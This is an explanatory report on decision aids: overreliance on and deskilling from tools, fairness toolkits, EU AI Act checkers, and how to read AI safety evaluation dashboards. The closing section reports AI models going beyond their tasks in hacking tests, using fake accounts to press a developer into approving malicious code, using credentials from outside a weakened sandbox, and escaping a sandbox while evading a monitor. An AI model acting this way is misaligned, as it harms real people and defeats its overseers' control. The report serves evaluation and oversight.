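Glover, Prawitt and Spilker (1997), in *The Influence of Decision Aids on User Behavior*, suggest that a structured tool might also hold back learning, because inexperienced users may work through it mechanically without getting involved in the judgement. The risk comes from tools that users can complete without thinking about the concepts behind the task, such as a form where they enter only each wall's U-factor. Glover and colleagues also examined whether people rely on an aid even when they know that it leaves out something relevant. To the extent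 that they do, a warning in the manual about what the tool omits will give little protection.

*Tax software versus paper return* lends some support to the worry about learning. Students at an American university prepared an income tax return from the same information, either on paper or with software. Those who used paper reported more mental effort, and the study linked effort to "inferential" learning, which means working out what facts imply rather than just remembering them. Self-reported effort is a rough measure. No firm will go back to paper for its daily work, but a trainee could do the first few cases by hand. The REScheck calculation takes a few minutes for a simple house, and a designer who has done it once can see why better walls make up for worse windows.

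### Answering before the verdict appears

If a tool shows its verdict as soon as the user completes the form, the user never has to reach an opinion of their own. The tool could instead make the user record a prediction of whether the building will pass, and which entries will decide it, before showing the result. This is one type of "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they can accept a computer's advice. Other types make users wait for the advice or ask for it.

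Explaining an AI system's suggestions does not seem to stop people from accepting wrong ones, and some studies suggest that it makes them more likely to do so. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) therefore tested cognitive forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* and found that they reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations.

However, users were less satisfied with the forcing designs, according to a summary of *To Trust or to Think*. The designs also helped people more, on average, if they had a high "need for cognition", meaning that they were motivated to make a mental effort. A firm that makes its staff answer first may therefore give the least help to people who would rather rely on the software.

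Users who find the tool irritating may avoid it if it is optional. The emergency doctors described earlier hardly used an accurate equation once they had the choice. If the firm makes the tool compulsory, users in a hurry can type any answer to reach the verdict.

A tool can also give people only part of an explanation and leave them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, published in 2025, tested this in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. But people can check a short path or a misspelt word quickly, so the effect may be smaller for an energy model with hundreds of inputs.

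People who answer first may still abandon a correct answer. Goddard's GPs wrote their own prescriptions before seeing advice, and bad advice misled some of them. The main reason to answer first is that people can learn by comparing their answer with the tool's. A designer who expected the windows to decide the result, and finds that the roof did, has learned something about that type of building. This is the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill. But the feedback is only as good as the software, so the designer may also learn the checker's mistakes.

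The first answers also let the firm keep checking how well designers judge without the tool. If designers predicted the verdict correctly in 85% of cases last year and 75% this year, their manager should find out whether the buildings became harder or the designers' skills declined.

If a designer runs 300 checks a year and each prediction takes three minutes, the predictions take 15 hours a year, or about two working days. If the software prompted for a prediction on only one check in five, chosen at random, they would take three hours and the designer would still get 60 comparisons a year.

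### Feedback about confidence

A tool that records people's answers can also record how sure they were of them. Calibration feedback compares how sure people were with how often they were right. Someone who is 80% sure on average but right only 70% of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

Sieck and Arkes, whose participants guessed prospective jurors' views, found it hard to reduce overconfidence. Showing people the correct answer after each guess did not work. Neither did a bar chart comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, even though it showed separate results for cases where they had disagreed with the equation. Asking people from time to time whether they had been right in those disagreements led them to consult the equation in about 44% of later cases instead of 28%, but they remained just as overconfident.

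A more demanding version worked better. In the last experiment, 75 students made 60 judgements without the equation. About half of them then saw a chart of their results and answered questions about it from memory, including which way to adjust their confidence and by how much. The software did not let them continue until they answered correctly. All the students could then consult the equation on a new set of cases.

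| In the new cases | No feedback | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Were right | 64% | 68% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |

The students became more accurate because they used the equation more, and there is no sign that their own judgement improved. When Sieck and Arkes gave the same feedback to people who had no equation, confidence fell from about 75% to 71%, but accuracy hardly changed (56% without feedback and 58% with it). This kind of feedback therefore suits a firm whose staff ignore a good tool. If designers already trust their energy checker too much, learning how often they themselves are wrong could make them trust it even more, so they would also need to see how often the checker is wrong.

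### Explanations and screen layout

A designer whose building fails a compliance check may want to know why, and tools have long offered explanations. According to Sutton and colleagues, researchers began trying to teach users through these explanations more than thirty years ago, with modest success at best. This is partly because users rarely look for an explanation if finding it takes effort, as the professionals in Jensen's lie-detection study showed.

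Novices and experts also want different explanations. Arnold, Clark and colleagues studied this in *The Differential Use and Effect of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (2006). As Arnold and colleagues summarise the results, junior accountants mostly chose definitions, rules and help completing the task. Managers and partners more often asked why the system made a recommendation and what information it had used. In an energy checker, a novice might ask what a U-factor is and where to enter it, while an experienced designer would ask which inputs caused the fail.

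A novice who only asks where to enter the next number may never see an explanation of the reasoning behind the verdict. Arnold and colleagues therefore tested explanations that appeared automatically and became more advanced as users gained experience. In the same experiment, they tested whether arranging the screen the way experts organise their knowledge would help novices think more like experts.

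Researchers recruited junior accountants in Australia with one to three years' insolvency experience, and 67 of them completed three days of training. They had to decide what to do with a company in financial trouble, for example whether to close it, sell it or keep it running. Accountants don't normally make such decisions until they have at least five years' experience. The trainees watched re-enacted interviews with clients, suppliers and financiers, and read anonymised documents from real cases. After two practice cases without help, they worked through six more with INSOLVE, an expert system that imitates insolvency specialists' decisions.

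At each stage of a case, the trainees made a recommendation, saw INSOLVE's advice, revised their recommendation and wrote down their reasons. They then learned what the manager of the case had decided and why. All of them therefore answered before they saw the advice. The researchers varied two other things:

- **Layout.** The screen showed 25 pieces of information about the company, either in alphabetical order or on a map that placed and linked them the way experts do.
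- **Explanations.** These appeared either on request or automatically. The automatic ones began with definitions, moved on to the rules that INSOLVE was applying, and ended with how it reached its decisions.

To measure learning, the researchers asked the trainees, before and after the training, to arrange the 25 items on a screen with related items close together. Software converted each arrangement into a network of links and scored its closeness to a combined network from 14 experts on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual formula divides, for each item, the number of links that appear in both networks by the number that appear in either, and then averages the results across items. If a trainee links "cash flow" to four items and the experts link it to three, with two in common, that item scores 2/5, or 0.4. Arnold and colleagues treat a score above 0.3 as strong agreement. The experts' networks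 scored 0.588 when compared with one another.

| Layout | Explanations | Trainees | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | On request | 12 | 0.212 | 0.197 | −0.015 |
| Alphabetical | Automatic | 20 | 0.230 | 0.248 | +0.018 |
| Expert | On request | 13 | 0.248 | 0.272 | +0.024 |
| Expert | Automatic | 22 | 0.238 | 0.274 | +0.036 |

Trainees with the expert layout had final scores averaging 0.044 higher than those with the alphabetical one, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Automatic explanations raised scores by 0.025, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Trainees with both features scored hardly better than those with the expert layout alone (0.274 against 0.272). Arnold and colleagues suggest that a complex screen and compulsory explanations together may have overloaded people.

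The evidence that the explanations helped is weak. The published p-values, 0.01 for the layout and 0.10 for the explanations, fit one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided tests would give about 0.03 and 0.20. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, Arnold and colleagues described both effects as "positive" and dropped the word "significant", which they had used in 2018.

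The layout result has other problems. The trainees with the expert layout started 0.018 ahead, so they improved by only 0.026 more than the others. The analysis adjusts for starting scores but cannot rule out other differences between the groups. Everyone in a training session used the same version of INSOLVE, and firms sent people to whichever session suited them. The effect of a livelier group or a better-organised session could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the layout.

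The test also closely resembled the expert layout. Those trainees had spent almost two days looking at a map of the 25 items, and the test asked them to arrange the same items and compared the result with that map. They could have improved their scores by remembering the map without understanding the decision any better. Arnold and colleagues cite research in which similar scores predict performance and how well people retain a skill, but a score that someone gets by copying a map may not predict either.

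On the last afternoon, the trainees repeated their first two cases without INSOLVE, and many said afterwards that they found them very simple the second time. The 2018 paper reports no scores for those cases. Scoring them would have been a better test, because it could have shown whether the trainees with more expert-like networks made better decisions. New cases would have been better still, because the trainees could remember the old ones.

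All four groups used INSOLVE, so the experiment also cannot show whether a well-designed tool teaches as much as working without one. It suggests that answering first, giving reasons and getting feedback may not be enough for users to learn, because the group with neither design feature did all three and did not improve. That group had only 12 people, so the small fall in its score may be due to chance.

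Even so, a better layout is worth trying because it takes users little time. The energy checker's form could put the west windows next to their shading and the cooling they need, instead of listing all the windows on one page and all the equipment on another. The supplier would have to ask experienced designers how they group the entries, and could then test both layouts on buildings that users had not seen.

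### Time without the tool and the cost of slower work

How often people should work without the tool is harder to say. Natali (2025), reviewing research on AI and deskilling in medicine, thinks AI systems can also train doctors, for instance by adapting lessons to the learner. But Natali found no systematic evidence on how, when and for whom deskilling occurs, so nobody can yet calculate the right amount of unaided practice. A firm has to choose a starting amount and adjust it when test scores change. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that skills can fade unnoticed, so the firm can't wait for complaints.

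Re-enacting past cases is one way to fit in more practice. In the insolvency training, each case took about two hours, although the original work had lasted several weeks. A trainee could make more decisions in three days than in months of ordinary work, without putting a client at risk. Sutton and colleagues think this is a promising way to give junior staff a better understanding of the work, but they see simulations as a supplement and do not claim that simulations produce experts.

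A manager may object that clients will not pay for slower work. A competitor whose staff accept every verdict can finish sooner and charge less. The benefits of training arrive years later, and some of the people trained will have left by then. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to build systems that develop users' thinking and still produce work as fast as firms expect. The Finnish accountants' return to manual work shows how expensive slower work can be.

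This is a good objection to removing the tool altogether, but a weaker one to the cheaper options. A new layout is a one-time expense, and making predictions in one case out of five takes a few hours a year. Regular work without the tool costs the most, so a firm could reserve it for the people it expects to check the software's results later. The others would learn less, and the firm would have to choose its future reviewers early, perhaps before it knows who is good at the job.

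Audit firms say they already take precautions with AI tools by limiting them to narrow tasks, making their workings visible, training staff and usually leaving their use optional. These accounts come from *AI Use in Auditing* (Seethamraju and Hecimovic, 2025), which reports interviews with 14 people, most of them at the four largest firms and half of them partners. At one firm, more than 10,000 people in 14 countries use a shared AI platform. It is meant to go through large volumes of documents, such as those for operating expenses, and send the results to an auditor for review.

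Some of these precautions are weaker than they sound. Auditors may decline to use a well-developed tool, but their managers have to explain why, which makes using it the easier choice. One partner said that it often takes several years before the firm can make a tool compulsory, so some of today's optional tools may become compulsory later. The training is also largely about using technology. Another partner was not worried about early-career auditors losing the skills for routine tasks, because they were learning so many new technical skills. But those technical skills will not help an auditor judge whether an expense is genuine if the software has missed something.

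Seethamraju and Hecimovic acknowledge that their findings may be optimistic and want evidence from more people, including audit clients. They interviewed people who help choose or run these tools, and did not test what auditors could do without the tools.

The partner who was relaxed about routine skills also described a dilemma. If AI gets only small, simple tasks, it will not gain enough experience to work well, but if it gets tasks that require a lot of judgement, auditors will lose experience. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite a 2023 study by Samiolo and colleagues, which found that auditors need experience of low-value tasks before they can use AI well on more valuable ones. This casts doubt on the usual answer, which is to automate the routine work first. A firm could therefore have each new auditor check operating expenses by hand, and give them the AI tool for that task only after they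 pass an unaided test.

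## Choosing fairness and legal compliance tools for AI teams

Teams that build or buy AI systems usually choose existing compliance tools instead of designing their own. These include free code that checks whether a model treats groups of people differently and websites that check a system against a law. An employer that wants software to screen job applications might use both. Both give quick results, but these cover less than the words "fair" and "compliant" suggest.

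### What a fairness toolkit computes

A fairness toolkit is a code library that compares a model's results for different groups, such as men and women, and offers methods for reducing the differences. Two of the best-known are Fairlearn, which Microsoft started, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360).

One common comparison is the impact ratio. For software that suggests vacancies to job seekers, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the rate at which a group gets suggestions divided by the rate for the most privileged group. Values below 0.8 usually count as a sign of discrimination. This threshold is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American hiring guidelines.

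Suppose a screening tool sorts applications from 100 men and 100 women, and 60 people in each group are qualified for the job.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted, out of all 100 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 |
| Shortlisted, out of the 60 qualified | 48 | 30 | 0.63 |

The impact ratio is 0.84, so the tool passes. But it rejects half of the qualified women and only a fifth of the qualified men. The overall shortlisting rates look similar because the tool also shortlists 12 unqualified women and 2 unqualified men. A toolkit can also compare rejection rates among qualified applicants, but someone has to ask for that comparison and have a trustworthy record of who was qualified.

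Fairness measures can conflict, so switching to the other measure does not settle the matter. If the tool shortlisted exactly the 60 men and 40 women who were qualified, it would make no mistakes, but it would fail because its impact ratio would be 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. It could pass only by shortlisting some unqualified women or rejecting some qualified men. The employer might still be right to investigate, because the record of who is qualified may reflect past discrimination. Verheyden and colleagues note that researchers have proposed more than fifty fairness measures, many of them incompatible, and that choosing among them is a value judgement.

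Some harms appear in neither comparison. If blind applicants cannot complete the online form, they never appear in the data. The figures also can't show whether the employer should use such software at all, or whether the software collects information that applicants would rather keep private.

### What changed when practitioners got a toolkit

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, studied whether toolkits help people notice such harms. In 2022 they interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners during a realistic exercise on whether a hospital could predict which patients would return within 30 days. Twenty already knew Fairlearn or AIF360 and could use it. The other ten, who had no practical experience with fairness measures, did the exercise without a toolkit, had a tutorial on one, and then did a similar exercise about predicting people's use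 of medical services. The researchers could compare these newcomers before and after the tutorial, and with the established users.

Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally bring up fairness. Afterwards they discussed how their model's results might be unfair, weighed fairness measures against accuracy, and began to think about remedies. But Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that toolkits made practitioners more or less attentive to wider harms.

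Some participants also showed signs of compliance thinking. Six of the 10 newcomers to fairness work took the toolkit at face value, compared with 4 of the 9 people with more experience and 2 of the 11 with the most. These practitioners ran every available measure without considering what it meant, and called a model satisfactory once certain measures, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. One participant complained that many companies treat fairness as "just a small checkbox".

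The numbers are small. By a standard exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 6 of 10 and 2 of 11 about 8% of the time. The before-and-after comparison is also weak because nobody did both exercises without the tutorial in between. Newcomers said the interviewer's questions had opened their eyes more than the toolkit had, so some of their new awareness probably came from the conversation. The study shows that a checkbox culture can exist alongside toolkits, but it can't show how often toolkits cause one. Later writers have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) cites the checkbox remark as evidence of such a culture when arguing that fairness tools often encourage superficial compliance.

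How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than which toolkit they used. Of those who had learned the measures mainly through code, half looked at all of them without thinking about what they meant. The ten who had discussed the subject with researchers or colleagues from other fields all chose measures to suit the case. Courses did not reliably help. Four practitioners who had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits raised no harms during the interview, while one who had learned through worked cases identified several.

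Experience with machine learning also helped. Three practitioners who had a lot of it, but no experience of fairness, checked their models separately for different groups of patients without knowing that the technique had a name. People with some fairness training but little machine-learning experience often did not do this. Temperament may matter too, since people who choose to specialise in fairness may have been more critical to begin with.

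Employers could undermine even a well-trained practitioner. Participants said that their organisations often set no requirements about harm and left it unclear who was responsible. Some participants voluntarily set up training or looked for harms in their own models. Those who found a problem could report it, but the people who had ordered the model made the final decision on whether to use it. A company that installs a toolkit without giving anyone time or authority to act on the results is unlikely to benefit much from it.

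### Fitting the problem to the toolkit

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched eleven practitioners use Fairlearn and AIF360 for the first time. All eleven had encountered fairness problems in their jobs. They built a model to decide which secondary-school students needed extra tutoring, then tried both toolkits while thinking aloud.

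Seven of the participants started by predicting a number. Five of them switched to sorting students into categories because the toolkits supported that better. With predicted marks, a teacher can see that two students need almost the same amount of help, but a model that sorts students into "tutoring" and "no tutoring" may put those two in different categories. Only two participants objected to letting the toolkit determine the type of problem.

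Most participants copied example code from the documentation. Only one tried to work out what the choice of measure or sensitive attribute would mean. Copying is normal in programming and a sensible way to learn a new library, but it is riskier in fairness work because an example about bank loans may use a measure that makes no sense for tutoring.

Some participants also made a mistake that the toolkits probably did not cause, since they made it while preparing the data. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of these tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. None of the seven considered that other data might reveal the missing attribute, such as a career break for maternity leave revealing an applicant's sex.

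The study had no group without toolkits, and participants had only about an hour. The experiment may have caused some of their haste, though in an accompanying survey 14 of 24 practitioners said they would look for the fastest available solution at work too. The survey also shows why toolkits appeal to people. Of 39 respondents, 32 would explore one to learn more about fairness concepts, and only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness.

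### What has changed since 2022

Workplace practice has changed since these two studies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. In the earlier ones, fairness testing was often informal work by a keen individual or a company's response to public embarrassment. From 2023 on, many practitioners described established procedures, specialist roles and in-house tools. More of them consider possible bias at the start of a project.

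Practitioners' skills have not kept up with their awareness. The review found that they often still lack the training and organisational support to do this work well, and that tools often don't fit their products. Some fear that documentation will become a compliance exercise instead of a chance to think. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn and Gadiraju, 2025), a follow-up also based on 30 interviews, found that developers' concerns and practices followed no standard, and it reports misconceptions about harms and how to reduce them.

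It remains hard to say what the tools themselves contribute. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal why people skip a check, but they cannot establish whether they would have done better or worse without the toolkit. Also, most participants were American or European.

### Finding the worst-off group without understanding the score

More recently, Verheyden and colleagues measured understanding directly. They built FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly a program suggests vacancies to different groups of job seekers. It calculates four measures, including the impact ratio, and combines them into an overall fairness score using weights that the user can change. The researchers used artificial data in which they had planted biases, so they could check users' answers.

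Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers took a tutorial, answered questions about the measures and the score, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes, and answered the same questions again. The median score on the questions rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, though some of this small gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

Even so, 42 of the 70 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute they had chosen. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when they should have said "women". People who understood the measures better were not measurably more likely to succeed, but people who spent longer on the task were. The dashboard clearly shows the groups with the worst scores, so a user can find them without knowing how it calculates the scores. This helps someone who only needs to know where to look first, but it would not be enough for someone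 who has to choose between measures or explain to a rejected candidate why the system is fair.

How well people thought they understood the dashboard only weakly predicted their test results, with a correlation of 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement). Prior familiarity with fairness measures correlated much more strongly with how knowledgeable people felt (0.51) than with how well they scored (0.20, which in a sample this small could be zero). The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. A manager therefore can't assume that the person who seems most at ease with the dashboard can interpret it.

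These measures are easy to get backwards. Verheyden and colleagues at one point describe a high impact ratio as a sign of unfairness, although by their own definition a value near 1 means both groups get suggestions at nearly the same rate.

The participants took part online for pay, had never used the dashboard before, and faced no consequences for wrong answers. Regular users might learn more, or they might get into the habit of reading only the overall score. The study was too short to show which happens.

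### Checkers for the EU AI Act

Fairness is only one thing the law may require of an AI system. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses, such as most emotion recognition at work, and places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chatbots mainly have to meet transparency rules, and spam filters face few requirements. Working out which rules apply is difficult for a small company without a lawyer. Free online checkers are meant to help, and the most popular one had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

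*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools. Eight are questionnaires, two are chat assistants, and two analyse technical material such as model documentation or test results. The table lists various parts of the Act and how many of the 12 tools cover each.

| Part of the Act | Checkers that cover it |
|---|---|
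| Banned practices, and whether a system is high-risk | 10 |
| Transparency rules, for example for chatbots | 9 |
| Risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight | 5 |
| Record-keeping, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and registration | 3 |

Coverage is lower where the Act requires evidence. A few questions can establish that a system ranks job applicants and is therefore probably high-risk, but not whether its training data are suitable or whether a human can overrule it in practice. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covers the duties in the third and fourth rows, partly because some tools are designed only to classify systems. "Coverage" means only that a tool deals with a provision, and Tao and colleagues did not try to establish the correct legal answer in every case.

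They then put six invented systems through the eight questionnaires and studied the 48 resulting reports. All eight tools gave a risk level and listed duties, but only four stated the user's legal role, which matters because the company that develops a system and the company that uses it have different duties. Average report length ranged from 46 words to more than 1,000.

Many reports were vague. On average, 65% of the sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Tao and colleagues counted hedges with an automatic word search, which cannot distinguish evasion from proper caution. Some caution is right when the law depends on facts the tool does not have. A useful report would name the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer. Reports also contained 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", but only 52 gave the reader a practical instruction. The rest mostly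 restated legal duties.

Two of the 12 checkers give a compliance score whose basis is not always clear. The score may come from the user's own answers or from matching documents against a list, without any test of the AI system. One of the technical tools ties its scores to benchmark results, so a reader can at least find out which tests produced them. A company might treat similar-looking percentages from a self-completed form and from a series of tests as equally good evidence.

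None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether users' answers made sense. One questionnaire treated any use of "real-time biometric identification" as banned, although the ban is aimed at police use in public places. A private company could continue only by giving an inaccurate answer. One chat assistant classified the same system as banned when it used one language model, but correctly classified it as high-risk when it used a newer one. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from banned to high-risk after the user objected. The change was an improvement, but a developer could also object simply to try to get a more lenient answer.

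These checkers mainly serve people with little legal knowledge, and Tao and colleagues warn that relying on them may create a "false sense of compliance". The inference is reasonable, but Tao and colleagues studied the tools' output, not the people who read it. Users might take the hedging in that output as a warning and call a lawyer. An experiment could test this by giving some developers a checker and others only the Commission's guidance, then asking both groups which duties their system still has to meet.

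### Doubts about the methods

Professional AI auditors also have doubts about the tools themselves, not only about how others use them. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for doing so, and catalogued 390 tools. One auditor at a start-up was still not convinced that some of the methods were valid. Another pointed out that when a tool tests a model by changing its inputs, the resulting combinations may not describe any real person.

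SHAP, the best-known performance analysis tool in the catalogue, estimates how much each input contributed to a model's result, but its popularity doesn't guarantee its validity. Ojewale and colleagues cite research that such estimates are easy to misuse, and warn that explanation tools may give users false confidence. They also describe "audit washing", in which an organisation uses an audit to make an unethical practice look legitimate. For example, it might measure the accuracy of software that supposedly detects criminals from their faces without asking whether anybody should use it.

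One reason wider harms go unnoticed may be that few tools look for them. The catalogue has more than 180 tools for setting and managing standards and more than 110 for analysing performance, but only about 45 for discovering harms. The doubts auditors expressed in interviews are beliefs, and the researchers did not test the methods themselves. These doubts still give a buyer reason to ask a supplier for independent evidence that a method works.

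### What the tools are good for

A small company can use a free checker to learn within minutes that its recruitment software probably falls into the high-risk category, and then knows what to ask a lawyer. Tao and colleagues recommend using the checkers for this first orientation, not as proof of compliance. One of Ojewale's interviewees said that many organisations don't know where to start, so a tool with a built-in framework helps even though a template is not enough on its own.

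Toolkits also give people a shared vocabulary. One of Balayn's participants used toolkit results to discuss fairness with business colleagues who could not read code, and several people in the 2022 study by Deng and colleagues liked Fairlearn's charts for the same reason. Teams need to use these terms carefully, because some of Balayn's newcomers took "bias" to mean only a statistical error, such as a blood-pressure monitor that reads too high.

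Staff who raise concerns may gain the most from a compulsory fairness step. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist developed with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Many said that fairness depended on individuals willing to speak up and risk being seen as a nuisance. One described being the "annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no set point for raising objections. A compulsory step would give junior staff a reason to raise a problem without seeming difficult. It would also protect the time needed for fairness work, since busy teams drop work outside the official process first.

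Some of the same practitioners feared that teams would treat the checklist as a compliance exercise and complete it superficially, and one said that a required number of items would be easy to game. Madaio and colleagues therefore set no pass mark. Their checklist asks teams to look for possible harms to different groups and to define their own fairness criteria. However, a team under pressure can choose weak criteria, and a manager can't easily compare teams. The researchers did not test whether the checklist made products fairer, so its benefits are still only what practitioners expect.

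A pass line can also help or hurt someone who raises an objection. An engineer who finds an impact ratio of 0.7 has a strong argument for delaying a launch. If the ratio is 0.84, as in the screening example, a manager can use the same rule to dismiss a justified complaint about how the tool treats qualified women. A company that uses a pass line should therefore let staff raise problems that the score does not cover.

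### Questions to ask before adopting a tool

A team can answer most of these questions during a short trial.

- **Which harms worry us, and which of them does the tool measure?** The team should write its list before opening the tool, ideally with people whom the system will affect. Otherwise it may list only what the tool covers. Checking for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, for instance, takes separate safety evaluations.
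- **Who chooses the measure and the pass line?** Whoever does should be able to explain the choice to a person whom the system has rejected.
- **Does the tool get known cases right?** A lawyer can work out the answers for two or three systems in advance, including a borderline one. The team can then run them through the checker, reword an answer, and see whether the result changes when it shouldn't.
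- **What evidence supports each answer?** If the form asks whether a human can overrule the system, the team should attach a record of someone doing so.
- **Who updates the tool, and where does our information go?** A checker may lag behind changes in the law. Some are also unclear about how they store or reuse the confidential descriptions that users enter.
- **Do the users understand the result?** Verheyden and colleagues suggest short quiz questions inside the tool, such as whether the fairness score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse. A supplier could add these cheaply, and a team can ask them aloud in the meantime.
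- **Who has the time and authority to act on a bad result?** If nobody can delay a launch, the company should fix that before it pays for a tool.

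## Reading an AI safety evaluation dashboard

Developers use safety evaluations to test whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as help someone make a weapon or ignore the limits its operators set. Fairness toolkits and legal checkers do not test for these dangers. A dashboard collects the evaluation results on one screen. A typical row shows the name of the test, the new model's score, the scores of earlier models, and a verdict such as "low risk" or "threshold not reached".

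People with different jobs read the same row for different reasons. A researcher wants to know whether the test worked. An executive has to decide whether to release the model, and may spend only a minute or two on each result. An outside auditor asks whether the evidence supports the verdict, and a regulator wants to compare one company with another. The public mostly sees the results in a system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model.

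The evidence on deskilling and automation bias comes from other professions, so applying it to people who read AI safety dashboards is an inference. In the nearest case, Verheyden and colleagues tested a fairness dashboard and found that many people could identify the worst-off group without understanding the scores. Safety researchers often build the tests they read about, so they know far more about what is behind a row on the dashboard than a designer knows about how an energy checker works. Executives and regulators see only the finished row, so their position is probably closer to the designer's. Few tools exist to help them. Ojewale and colleagues found far fewer tools for communicating audit results than for evaluation.

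### How a row becomes a release decision

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes enough about its decisions for outsiders to trace how it made one. Its policy has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the lower one, CB-1, as meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

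Staff test the model, compare it with earlier ones, and judge which thresholds it has reached. They judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic then released the public version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. The decision to release it depended on those safeguards as well as the threshold judgement, so an executive who sees "CB-2 not reached" might wrongly conclude that the model is harmless.

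Three weeks later, Anthropic made the same judgement about Claude Opus 5.5, partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives as reasons that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Relying on the comparison saves work, but any mistake in the first judgement carries over to the second.

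Events outside a developer's own tests can also change a verdict. When Anthropic released an earlier model, Mythos 5, it described the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of the older Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then tested the model's hacking skills with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). After incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from very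 low to low.

No formula turns the results into these ratings. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes close calls under Anthropic's policy as "a function of vibes", with the company gathering a lot of data and then deciding how it feels about them. Mowshowitz adds that this usually leads to good decisions. But someone who sees only the verdict can't tell how carefully it was reached.

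### The sandbox row

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

One row in the results concerns a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often the model used files, passwords or other credentials from outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

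The row measures how often the model strays when straying is easy. It does not measure whether the model could escape a sandbox if it tried, which AISI tested on a pre-release version with its safeguards off. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. Researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

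Together, the 3.1% and 45% results suggest that the model rarely strays in Anthropic's test but has become better at avoiding detection. A reader might wrongly conclude from the 3.1% alone that the model could not get out, or from the 45% alone that it usually does. A company that trusts the model to behave well could rely on the 3.1%, but a security team planning for when it doesn't needs the 45%.

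The precision of a score also depends on the number of scenarios. One in 32 and 31 in 1,000 both come to 3.1%, but Wilson's formula gives a range of about 0.6% to 16% for the first and about 2% to 4% for the second. The fall from 39% is too large to be chance even with 32 scenarios. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% would not be meaningful even with 1,000, so the row gives no reason to prefer Mythos 5.2 to Opus 5.5.

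A reader should also ask how hard the testers tried to draw the behaviour out. They weakened the sandbox, but another month spent on more tempting scenarios might have produced a higher rate. If the developer trained the new model on similar scenarios, the low rate may not carry over to different ones. The row should also show how serious the cases were. If the behaviour in 3.1% of scenarios involved only a harmless log file, release is much easier to justify than if the model had taken an administrator's password.

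### Why evaluation awareness weakens a pass

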